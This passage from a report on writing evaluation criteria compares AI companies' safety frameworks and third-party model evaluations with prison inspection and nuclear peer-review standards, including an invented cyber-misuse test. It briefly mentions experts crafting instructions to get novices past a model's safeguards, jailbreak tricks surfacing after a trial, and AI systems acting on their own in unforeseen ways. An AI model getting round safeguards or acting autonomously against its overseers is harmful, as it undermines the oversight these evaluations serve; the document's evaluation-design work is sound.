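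An evaluator who wants to judge a company's framework rather than just apply it can borrow questions from the older standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), an Oxford research memo, shows which questions would be most useful. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and safety standards from fields such as medical devices.

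The frameworks often leave out a definition of risk, the reasons for the company's thresholds, and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. Most are also vague about the money and staff for carrying out their commitments. In the cyber case, the 50% threshold measures skill. To follow the risk-management standards, the company would describe the harm that a model with that skill could do, estimate its severity and likelihood, and explain why it accepts that risk. Two companies with thresholds at 50% on different tests could then compare the risks instead of the percentages.

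The general standards also have gaps. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly cover incident reporting, while some company frameworks provide channels for reporting serious incidents. Standards of this kind rarely mention outside stress tests. They are also abstract, whereas the company frameworks name specific dangers and set capability thresholds that trigger action. Finally, the standards are slow to change. ISO reviews them every five years, and a company can rewrite its framework several times in that period.

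Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. A future standard would require companies to justify their thresholds and to specify in advance what actions an assessment could lead to, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release or an end to development. It would also require an assessment of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

The comparison covers what companies wrote in 2025, not what they did, and a company with a thin framework may still have careful engineers. Like the human-rights standards, the risk-management standards do not specify how much risk is acceptable.

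### STREAM and three biology reports

No one can judge whether a result is reassuring unless the company reports how it got the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its checklist includes the number of questions in a test, the performance of human experts on it, and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out.

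*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these companies because their reports were unusually detailed. For most tests, two analysts independently marked each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and recorded their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements, settled a few by majority vote, and invited the companies to object. The checklist has 28 items, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading.

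The reports left out a great deal. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable items for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. But at least one company provided at least part of the information for 16 of the 23 items, so all three could have improved by copying one another. None gave a sample question, full details of how its testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

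The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed, shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models on a harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended version only later, but OpenAI had not warned readers that the easier version might be unable to show a difference between the models.

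The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the rest. The comparison is slightly rough because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, a health ministry would draw quite different conclusions if it knew that the model did better than many virologists, and not just better than the previous model.

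All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that the scoring was partly subjective. The reports came out before the standard, so the low scores are evidence of ordinary practice in early 2025, not of companies ignoring a rule. A full score would show only that outsiders could check the company's reasoning, since a company could disclose everything about its tests and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

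### Inspectors from the next power station

The writers of a standard decide what it leaves out. State senator Jerry McNerney has called on both AI companies and governments to set up standards committees, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The American nuclear industry has worked with such committees for decades.

Electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its review teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each nuclear plant about every two years. They compare what they find with INPO's *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which the industry wrote. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

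An engineer who runs a reactor can spot a shortcut that a civil servant might miss, and plant staff may speak more openly to a colleague. The ratings also have consequences, because chief executives learn how their peers' plants did and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, since the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, but the companies do not appear to have set themselves easy criteria.

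INPO had much less success at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which it had criticised for years. Little changed until the NRC shut the plant down in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing letter, and the company's top executives left. The industry's criteria had been strict enough to identify a badly run plant, but the owner didn't deal with the problem until a regulator used its power to close the plant.

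In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's reviewers nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it. INPO also keeps its plant reports and ratings confidential, so people who live near a plant cannot find out how INPO rated it.

The conditions that made INPO strict are largely absent in AI. If one reactor has a serious accident, federal law makes the operators of all the others contribute to the compensation, so each has a direct financial interest in the others' safety. In INPO's early decades, most utilities also had regional monopolies, so they didn't lose customers to one another by being careful. AI companies compete for the same customers, no comparable law makes them share the cost of a rival's accident, and no American regulator licenses frontier models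 as the NRC licenses reactors. An INPO for AI would probably have good technical criteria but less power to make its worst member meet them.

### Evaluators who write their own rules

Evaluators wrote AEF-1, and its rules may suit their own interests. Conrad Stosz, its first-named author, works at Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR. Transluce's launch event announcement, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists him as a former acting director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Some overlap is unavoidable because few people have the experience to write such documents.

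In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through donors and staff. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, is more useful for drafting criteria because it looks for loopholes in AEF-1. He argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers, such as an offer of four times the evaluator's salary made during the evaluation. AB 1405's 12-month rule on former employees closes part of this gap for registered auditors in California.

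Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot deal with evaluators' hope of future access, a version of the soft pressure that Rif Saurous described to California's senators. Disclosure would not remove this pressure. To do that, a company would have to commit to giving evaluators access over several models, or someone other than the company would have to assign them.

SecureBio, which helped develop AEF-1, has published practices that go further than the standard. It keeps some test tasks entirely private and regularly compares models' scores on the private and shared tasks. If a model solved, say, 80% of the shared tasks but only 50% of equally difficult private ones, SecureBio would have good reason to suspect the model had seen the shared tasks in training. It also puts distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can search for leaks, and gives companies only summary scores so they cannot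 train a model on the tasks it failed.

SecureBio's rules on publication are just as important. Companies see a report in advance and can identify confidential business information, but they cannot redact results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers do not have to rely on the company's summary. By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's May 2026 review.

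SecureBio accepts money from companies to cover its costs for some assessments, and discloses this. It wrote these rules itself and can change them, just as an AI company can change its safety framework. It promises a dated changelog, which would let an outsider see if it dropped a rule shortly before a difficult assessment. But someone who accuses SecureBio of breaking the rules has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to.

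### Industry drafting and its safeguards

The best argument for letting AI companies help write standards is that they know things nobody else does. Their engineers have seen which prompts bring out a model's hidden abilities and which safeguards fail under heavy use. They can also act faster than a formal committee. CEN and CENELEC had to take an exceptional step to speed up their AI standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive result in consultation can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a weak requirement may stay in the standard until then, even if someone has pointed it out.

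The argument against relying on these standards is that companies help write them and have a financial interest in requirements they already meet. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that, at a Stanford workshop in 2024, Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Industry-wide drafting reduces this problem because rivals read one another's proposals, but the need for consensus can let the most reluctant company decide the standard. If four companies would accept extra safeguards once a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, but a fifth insists on 60%, the committee can adopt 60% or require each company to set "an appropriate threshold".

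Governments and researchers with little money have the opposite difficulty, since they may attend and still have no say in the rules. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from labelling data to designing tasks, but no published record shows it running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content from having authority over the framework, meaning over what counts as harm and how to score it. A drafting committee could be divided in the same way, with many participants but only a few who control the text.

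JTC 21 has a task group on inclusiveness, whose *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is meant to help a wider range of people take part. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Participation helps most when someone outside the committee can also reject the result, as the European Commission can by declining to list a standard.

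*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) proposes a stronger safeguard for general-purpose AI in Europe, a public taskforce that would update evaluation standards, vet evaluators and audit their methods. Under one possible setup, its members would have to be independent of industry. The model for governing evaluators' conduct is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to take over the regulation of listed companies' auditors from the accounting profession. By law, exactly two of the board's five members must be current or former certified public accountants, so the board includes people who understand audits but they cannot outvote the other members.

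Drafters could also divide the work within a single standard, much as California's experts propose to divide it between the state and verifiers. Company engineers would specify how to run a hacking test and check the logs. A body that answers to the public would set the threshold, because engineers have no special authority to decide how much risk a hospital or a water company should bear.

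## Turning a general norm into criteria that can be tested

A public body may have the authority to set a threshold, but someone still has to write the criterion that contains it. Norms such as "no child in detention shall suffer inhuman treatment" and "the risk must be acceptable" are too general to test. Getting from a norm like these to a usable criterion takes seven steps:

1. Collect the norms that bear on the subject.
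2. Resolve any conflicts between them.
3. State the outcome expected.
4. List indicators of that outcome.
5. Name the evidence for each indicator.
6. Set the threshold.
7. Record the source of each choice.

In practice, drafters go back and forth between steps. If they can't name any evidence for an indicator, they have to rewrite the indicator, and sometimes the outcome too. Some steps also involve value judgements about what matters or how much harm is tolerable, which research can inform but not settle. Drafters should mark these judgements so that critics know whether they are disputing a fact or a priority.

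### Isolation at a very small detention centre

Bimberi, the only youth detention centre in the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), has 40 beds and often holds fewer than 20 young people. In 2023 the ACT Inspector of Correctional Services planned a visit there to examine only isolation. Her office already had general standards for youth detention, but isolation at Bimberi could mean many things, including a ten-minute "time out", a lockdown, a week in medical quarantine, or being the only girl in a unit. The office therefore wrote a separate set of criteria, *Children and Young People Detention Expectations* (2023).

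The drafters collected norms from treaties, non-binding UN rules, the findings of UN committees, Red Cross guidance, the standards of inspectorates in Britain, New Zealand and other parts of Australia, statements by medical associations, and academic research. Outside experts commented on drafts.

Much of this material covered only solitary confinement. The Mandela Rules' definition requires at least 22 hours a day, which excludes a child who spends 20 hours a day alone, and in the first hour nobody knows how long the isolation will last. The drafters therefore applied many of the same protections to every form of isolation. Where they extended a rule, they usually wrote "adapted from" in the endnote and named the original. For example, the requirement to review each decision at least daily comes from European guidance on solitary confinement. A manager at Bimberi who thinks the inspector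 went too far can compare the criterion with the original rule.

The office also studied the territory's own laws, policies and procedures, but these "were not determinative" of the content of its criteria, as Rebecca Minty, the inspector, and her adviser Andreea Lachsz explain in the newsletter of the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights. According to the inspectorate's report, *Isolation of children and young people at Bimberi Youth Justice Centre* (2023), some children lived alone on a wing, and no legal framework or safeguards covered this. Minty could fault the practice because her criteria require a legal basis and a right of review for any isolation. Criteria copied from local law would have given her no grounds to do so, because there was no local rule to break.

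The Expectations also draw on local law, citing the territory's Human Rights Act, which binds the detention centre directly. Local facts influenced them even more. In 2023, 27% of adult prisoners in the territory were Aboriginal, compared with about 2% of its population. The Expectations therefore emphasise that staff should not isolate Aboriginal children who are away from their ancestral lands, a point taken from Western Australia's standards.

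### Separation rules that leave a child alone

International rules require detention centres to keep children who are awaiting trial apart from those serving sentences, and girls apart from boys. In a large institution, this protects them. But Bimberi often holds only one girl, so strict separation could leave her in something close to solitary confinement, which would break another rule.

The Expectations keep the rule that children awaiting trial must be separated from sentenced children, except in exceptional circumstances, and note the risk of isolation in a small jurisdiction. The warning is useful, but it doesn't settle whether separation or avoiding isolation should take priority. One inspector might fault Bimberi for letting a boy awaiting trial eat with sentenced boys, while another might fault it for making him eat alone. A more specific version would require staff to let children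 mix under supervision whenever separation would leave one of them without company. The drafters would have to defend putting company ahead of separation as a value judgement.

They handled another conflict better. The Expectations rule out isolating a child to protect property or maintain good order. The endnote cites a 2011 report by a UN expert on torture as an example of contrary views, which it calls dated. Readers who prefer the older position can therefore find it and see why the inspectorate rejected it.

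### Where the text exceeds the minimum

The ACT Inspector of Correctional Services states that the Expectations surpass minimum international standards. The clearest example is a ban on solitary confinement for every child, for any reason and any length of time. The UN's rules for detained juveniles prohibit it as a punishment but don't rule out other justifications. The inspectorate cites UN committees and the World Medical Association in support of its stricter ban. The Expectations also call for two hours of fresh air a day, while the Mandela Rules require one.

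Some thresholds come with a reason. For example, staff must assess an isolated child's well-being face to face within an hour, because children experience time differently from adults. This explains why the limit is an hour rather than a day, but it doesn't prove that an hour is better than 90 minutes.

The 15-day limit on any form of isolation is less convincing. Under the Mandela Rules, solitary confinement becomes "prolonged", and therefore forbidden in all cases, at 15 consecutive days. The Expectations apply the same limit to milder forms of isolation without a note explaining why. The ACT Inspector of Custodial Services' *Children and Young People Detention Expectations* (2025), the current edition under the office's new name, keeps the limit.

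### What the first inspection changed

When inspectors arrived in June 2023, Bimberi was still isolating every new arrival for six or seven days because of COVID-19. People outside no longer had to isolate even if they tested positive, and the territory's chief health officer had lifted the restrictions on the centre months earlier. The inspection team, which included a doctor with experience in custody, considered the current risk from the virus and practice elsewhere, and concluded that the isolation was no longer justified. After an urgent letter to the minister, the centre began releasing children from quarantine once they had a negative rapid test and no symptoms.

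Six or seven days of isolation is less than half the 15-day limit, so an inspector applying only that limit would have passed the centre. The team instead applied the requirement that isolation be a last resort and as short as possible. This requirement is much less reliable than a numerical limit, because the team had to judge how dangerous the virus still was, but it allowed them to identify the worst problem at Bimberi.

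The visit also led to a new criterion. Nurses wore gowns, masks, face shields, gloves and hair covers to examine frightened new arrivals, at a time when nobody outside had to wear a mask. The inspectorate then wrote a more detailed expectation that staff use protective equipment in proportion to the risk, because it can affect trust and communication and cause trauma. This point has no endnote, presumably because it came from the visit. Inspectors often learn what a criterion should cover by seeing something go wrong, but it would be unfair to mark an operator down under a criterion written after the visit.

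Specifying evidence that inspectors could obtain proved harder than specifying the outcome. The Expectations list what a centre should record each time it isolates a child, including the reason, the duration, the alternatives staff tried and who authorised it. Inspectors at Bimberi asked for access to the electronic case records a month in advance but could not get into them. The records also held sensitive child-protection files that the system could not separate out. Inspectors relied on paper registers instead, and too few staff answered their survey for the results to be representative. Two girls were at the centre during the visit, but both left before they could be interviewed, so inspectors had no first-hand accounts from the group most likely to end up alone. Drafters should therefore check that evaluators can get the evidence specified in a criterion, and should name a second source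 in case they can't.

### From "acceptable risk" to a test with novices

The same steps apply to the invented cyber case, where the model solved 45 tasks and the company's own threshold was 50. All the numbers that follow are invented too.

Norms are easy to find in Europe's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the UN Guiding Principles, but none of these documents specifies an acceptable probability.

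These criteria also conflict with the needs of the people they protect. A model that refused every question about hacking would be safer in a burglar's hands but useless to a technician checking a dentist's network for weaknesses. The drafter can avoid much of this conflict by regulating what an unskilled attacker can achieve with the model rather than which topics it discusses.

That leads to the outcome that a person with no hacking skills cannot use the released model to break into the network of an ordinary small business. No trial can prove that this will never happen, so someone has to decide how many break-ins are tolerable. Suppose a public body decides on 100 a year, on the grounds that police and insurers could help that many extra victims but not 1,000. This is the criterion's central value judgement, because the body is accepting losses for 100 businesses in return for the model's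 benefits to everyone else.

To gather evidence, the evaluator gives novices the released model, with its safeguards on, and two weeks to break into a copy of a typical small firm's network. The evaluator keeps the full logs. The main indicator is the share of novices who break in. The other indicators are how often the company's monitoring stops them and whether an expert can write instructions that get a novice past the safeguards.

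If about 10,000 unskilled people a year would try, 100 break-ins correspond to a threshold success rate of 100 / 10,000 = 1%. If 300 novices try and none succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. With only 60 novices and no successes, the rate could still be almost 5%, or nearly 500 break-ins a year.

A trial with 300 people is expensive, so the company's 100 tasks can be used to decide when one is necessary. Suppose that in trials of earlier models, novices broke in only with models that could solve at least 40% of such tasks. The drafter could then require a trial for any model that solves 30 or more. A model able to solve 40% would score below 30 less than 2% of the time, so the lower threshold allows for an unlucky result. This would give the 30% threshold a justification it previously lacked, and the model that solved 45 would need a trial before release.

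The record of choices might look like this:

| Choice | Source | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Protect ordinary small businesses from unskilled attackers | The drafter, guided by the norms on severe harm | Value judgement |
| Tolerate at most 100 break-ins a year | A public body, with reasons | Value judgement |
| Assume 10,000 people a year would try | Police figures and the company's records of misuse | Estimate |
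| Allow a success rate of at most 1% | 100 divided by 10,000 | Arithmetic |
| Test 300 novices and allow no successes | Statistics, at 95% confidence | Arithmetic, once someone has judged 95% to be enough |
| Hold the trial if a model solves 30 tasks or more | Trials of earlier models, plus a margin | Evidence and judgement |

If the police later found that 50,000 people a year were trying, the evaluator could recalculate the threshold without reopening the argument about the 100 break-ins.

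The criterion still rests on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should have to publish and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, and three of the assumptions they list apply here. The first is that the testers have considered every relevant threat. A test with novices would miss a gang that uses the model to attack hospitals, so that danger needs its own criterion. The second is that failure in the test implies failure in real life, which would be false if real firms had much weaker passwords than the copy. The third is that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, but a trick for getting around the safeguards might appear online a month after the trial.

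If a developer can't justify such assumptions, Barnett and Thiergart would have it stop development. That is a very demanding remedy for a criterion about small businesses, where restricting access to the model might be enough. They consider the assumptions more defensible for human misuse than for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm in ways that human testers wouldn't think of. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about the harm AI systems might cause on their own.

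### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Evaluators with many criteria often want to combine the results into one score. The most detailed attempt for AI safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*.

The criteria come from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI, and each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has described the most risk it will accept in each area, for instance in terms of economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from biological weapons. A written scenario is enough. Meta scored 75% on this criterion because its framework describes the outcomes the company must prevent in each area. Google DeepMind scored 10%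 because it referred to "severe harm" without defining it.

Scores could be 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. Firm promises earned more than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was, and gave the four groups of criteria equal weight. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. The paper publishes the weights, and quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so that a company can dispute any score.

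| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Cohere (lowest) | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

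A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so the low scores aren't just a result of impossible standards. On some criteria, such as promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, all twelve companies scored zero.

The paper acknowledges three limits. Its scores reflect what companies had written, not what they did, so a careful company with a thin document would score badly. They also reflect whether a framework contained certain elements, not how good those elements were, so a company could earn points for a clearly defined danger threshold that was far too high to prevent anything. Scoring also required judgement, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserved 25% or 50%.

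Two more facts should affect how people use the ranking. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third. A framework written with SaferAI's advice would naturally suit SaferAI's criteria, so the third place is weaker evidence of quality, even if nobody favoured G42. First place went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the general pledge to pause.

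### How weights decide a ranking

Company A scores 80 for security and 30 for testing. Company B scores 50 and 55. If security counts for 60% and testing for 40%, A gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 and B gets 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 55 = 52. With the weights reversed, A gets 50 and B gets 53, so B ranks first even though neither company has changed anything.

A leads whenever security gets more than about 45% of the weight. No measurement can establish whether security should get that much, because the choice of weights is a value judgement, even when it looks like a technical detail. Someone worried about thieves would give security a high weight, while someone worried about undiscovered dangers would give it a low one.

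The choice of weights can also change the ranking in Stelling and colleagues' results. With equal weights, Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point. If identifying and analysing risks counted for 30% each, and treating risks and governance for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6 to 32.1. Those weights would be easy to defend, since a company can hardly treat a risk it has not identified. OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the paper's results table but 39% in its discussion. With the higher figure and equal weights, the two companies would tie. Cohere scored far below both in all four groups, so no choice of group weights could lift it above them.

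Equal weights aren't quite neutral, although *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems, describes them as a neutral default. The result depends on how the drafter divides the criteria. At equal weights, A beats B by 55 to 52.5. If the drafter splits testing into two criteria, such as tests before and after release, and each company keeps its testing score on both, A falls to about 47 and B rises to about 53. The proposal's better advice is to calculate the ranking under at least three sets of weights and report any reversals.

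Averages also allow a strength to make up for a failure, so a company with excellent security can score well even if it barely tests its models. One remedy is to multiply the scores instead of adding them, which makes low scores count more. The square root of 80 × 30 is about 49, and the square root of 50 × 55 is about 52, so B now scores higher even with equal weights. But a company could still pass with a dangerous weakness if its other scores were high enough.

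A minimum score for each essential criterion is safer. If the minimum for testing were 40, A would fail, however good its security. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends such minimums for software that reads financial documents, and treats any combined score as secondary. It also recommends choosing weights to suit the intended use and publishing them before the evaluation. An evaluator who chose the weights afterwards could set them to make a preferred system win.

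How an evaluator combines results within a single criterion matters just as much. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a tool for producing evidence under Europe's Code of Practice. The tool can use either a model's average score across different conditions or its worst one. If a model scores 90 for safety in four conditions and 10 in the fifth, its average is 74. That average may be a fair guide for a company tracking ordinary use, but an attacker will look for the fifth condition. Users can also adjust how much a model's general capability lowers its score. Being able to change these settings is useful for exploring the data, but an evaluator giving a verdict should fix both in advance.

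### Common drafting faults

Some criteria give credit for detailed documentation. In SaferAI's study, Amazon scored highest on protecting models from theft, at 74%, partly because its framework spends nearly three pages on security and names its encryption standards. A company with identical encryption but only one paragraph about it would have scored lower. This scoring is reasonable in a study of public promises, but a buyer shouldn't read the score as a measure of security. Evaluators who visit the operator can gather better evidence. For example, Canberra's Expectations require staff to show that they tried every alternative before isolating a child. A ticked box on a form would be weak evidence of that, so an inspector should also ask the child whether anyone tried to talk things through first.

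Compound criteria cause a different problem. Under one of the Expectations, isolation must be exceptional, a last resort, as short as possible and never longer than 15 days. Bimberi's quarantine met the last of these requirements and failed the others. If inspectors had to give a single rating, one might fail the centre and another might mark it "partly met", and the centre couldn't tell from either rating what to fix. Four separate criteria would work better. If the results feed into a score, the drafter has to divide the original weight among the four, or isolation will count four times as much as before.

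People can also start to treat indicators as requirements. The ACT Inspector of Custodial Services' *ACT Standards for Youth Detention Places* (2024) avoids this, much like the English Expectations, by listing indicators that "may demonstrate" that a centre meets a standard and adding that they may not apply to every child. The isolation Expectations are less clear, because their sub-points mix outcomes, indicators and records without labelling which is which. A centre that kept no video of an isolation might not know whether it had failed a requirement or merely lacked one piece of evidence.

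The most serious fault is a threshold without a reason. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's framework puts its limit for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve companies documented how it decided what level of risk to accept, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company had a good reason for its figure. Publishing the reasons also makes a threshold harder to change quietly. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version dropped the multiple and the dates, and referred only to "historical rates". An evaluator could have tested a model against the old threshold, and if the company had published a reason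 for it, it would have had to explain what had changed.

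## Consulting on criteria and publishing them

The Canberra inspectors did not realise that their criteria should cover protective equipment until they saw how nurses at Bimberi dressed to examine new arrivals. Drafters can find some gaps like this sooner by asking the people who live and work in a place. But operators who comment on a draft have an interest in making the criteria easier to meet, so drafters need to decide beforehand what each group can change.

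### Drafting with the people inside

When the Australian state of Tasmania began writing criteria for its new detention-monitoring body in 2022, none of its staff had experience with this work. It hired outside experts, including Neil Morgan, a former prison inspector from Western Australia, and a former deputy commissioner of Tasmania's police, who wrote the criteria for police cells. Morgan and two Tasmanian officials describe the process in the newsletter of the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights. The experts visited five adult prisons, the youth detention centre, and police and mental health facilities, and talked to managers and frontline staff. The project also consulted detained adults and young people, the departments that run the institutions, the Aboriginal legal service and the public.

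The Tasmanian National Preventive Mechanism (NPM) published its draft criteria in November 2023, as appendices to its *Implementation report of the Tasmanian National Preventive Mechanism* (2023). It published the finished criteria for adults, *Expectations adult custodial centres* (2025), in June 2025.

Each of these groups knows different things, and none of them should control the whole text. A workable division looks like this:

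| Group | What its comments can change | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's managers and staff | Facts about how the place works, what evidence exists, how long a change would take | The outcome, or a minimum set by law or human-rights standards |
| The people the criteria protect | Which harms the criteria cover, which indicators show how staff really treat people | Protections that other people depend on |
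| Subject experts | Whether an indicator measures the outcome, the estimates behind a threshold | How much harm is tolerable |
| The public and campaign groups | Priorities and other value judgements | Findings of fact |

Suppose a draft criterion requires staff to answer a cell bell within five minutes. If a manager points out that the bells have no log, the drafter needs another source of evidence. If the manager says there are too few staff to answer in time, the limit stays and the prison fails it. A prisoner might add that officers meet the limit by switching the bell off from the office. The drafter should then change the indicator, and would be unlikely to learn of this problem from the manager.

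The same applies to a test of an AI model. The company's engineers can show that a task contains a bug or that a trial would take three months instead of one, but they can't raise the number of break-ins the public has to tolerate.

### "In the better prisons"

HM Inspectorate of Prisons, England's prison inspectorate, consulted on a new edition of its criteria for men's prisons from 3 January to 17 February 2017. In *Public consultation on new expectations for adult male prisons* (2017), it explained that it had shortened the lists of indicators, made them "more aspirational", and based them on what inspectors usually found in the better prisons. It wanted to make clear that prisons could choose how to meet each expectation.

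The Prison Reform Trust (2017) objected to the words "in the better prisons, we usually find…", which appeared throughout the draft. It warned that prisons might pick and choose among the expectations, and that the managers of a struggling prison might decide theirs was not a "better prison" and accept lower standards. Many of the expectations reflected legal duties that apply to all prisons. The Trust asked the inspectorate to state what the law required, and supplied a rewritten safety section as a model.

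HM Inspectorate of Prisons dropped the phrase from its July 2017 text and replaced it with a note allowing other ways of meeting the expectation, which still introduces each list. Prisons could still choose their methods, but the text no longer implied that only good prisons had to try to meet the expectation.

Several of the Trust's smaller requests also appear in the final text. The draft wording was that prisoners "have their own supplies of hygiene items", which a prison could satisfy by leaving them to buy their own soap. The Trust pointed out that the Prison Rules require prisons to provide it, and the final wording is that prisoners "are provided with" basic items. The Trust also wanted segregation to be a last resort, and exceptional for anyone at risk of suicide. Both requirements are in the final text, and the second was still in the inspectorate's criteria when Bedford's segregation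 unit failed badly in 2023. But the inspectorate did not add the Trust's requirement that force be non-discriminatory to the expectation on force, and it kept the phrase "problematic behaviour", which the Trust considered too vague.

The inspectorate only partly addressed the main objection. The final text still doesn't separate legal minimums from good practice. A few indicators, such as the one on cell furniture, begin with "as a minimum", but the note applies to those lists too. Clinks, which supports voluntary organisations working in criminal justice, had held workshops with 95 people from 70 organisations. It welcomed a new expectation on creative activities and a stronger indicator on work with charities, but complained that the document was still aspirational when participants had asked for a baseline.

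The inspectorate could have answered both organisations by labelling each indicator "minimum" or "good practice". Drafters of AI criteria could do the same from the start. They should also publish which comments they rejected and why, so that readers can tell whether the operator's objections counted for more than the prisoners'. When the inspectorate revised its criteria again, it promised feedback to everyone who replied (HM Inspectorate of Prisons, *Consultation on Expectations for men in prison*).

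### What publication does in New Zealand

In 2017, New Zealand's prison inspectorate set out to inspect all 18 of the country's prisons, at first using standards it had not published. A prisoner or journalist who read a critical report could not look up the standards behind it. The inspectorate codified its standards in August 2019 and announced them the following February in *Inspection Standards to guide prison inspections* (Office of the Inspectorate, 2020). It now puts printed copies in prison libraries and offers general information about the standards in Māori, Samoan, Fijian, Tongan and Chinese.

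A prisoner can use a published standard to check on staff every day, which an inspector can't do. For example, if the library copy says how quickly staff should answer a cell bell, the prisoner can time them each night and quote the rule in a complaint. Publication also helps staff. Janis Adair, the chief inspector, writes in the newsletter of the Expert Network on External Prison Oversight and Human Rights that she wants the standards to guide staff's daily work rather than just make them "inspection-ready".

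Publishing the standard matters even more in New Zealand because the inspectorate is part of the Department of Corrections, which runs the prisons. Adair describes the office as operationally independent, and she has reported directly to the department's chief executive since 2019, but the office is not strictly an external evaluator. If it were too lenient with a prison, readers could at least compare its report with the published standard.

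In 2023 Adair commissioned an outside review. Steven Caruana, an adviser at the Australian Human Rights Commission, compared the standards with 14 international agreements and with practice in Australia, Britain and Ireland. A senior New Zealand lawyer examined domestic developments, and a disability expert also reviewed the text. The revised standards came out in July 2024. An outside review like this is a good way to find outdated or missing criteria, although the inspectorate chose the reviewers and decided what to do with their advice.

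A separate body provides a stronger check. The Office of the Ombudsman, which produced the *OPCAT Report on an unannounced inspection of Waikeria Prison* (2026), is outside the department and has its own published expectations for prisons. If the two bodies reached very different conclusions about the same prison, readers would know to ask why.

### Preparing for a published test

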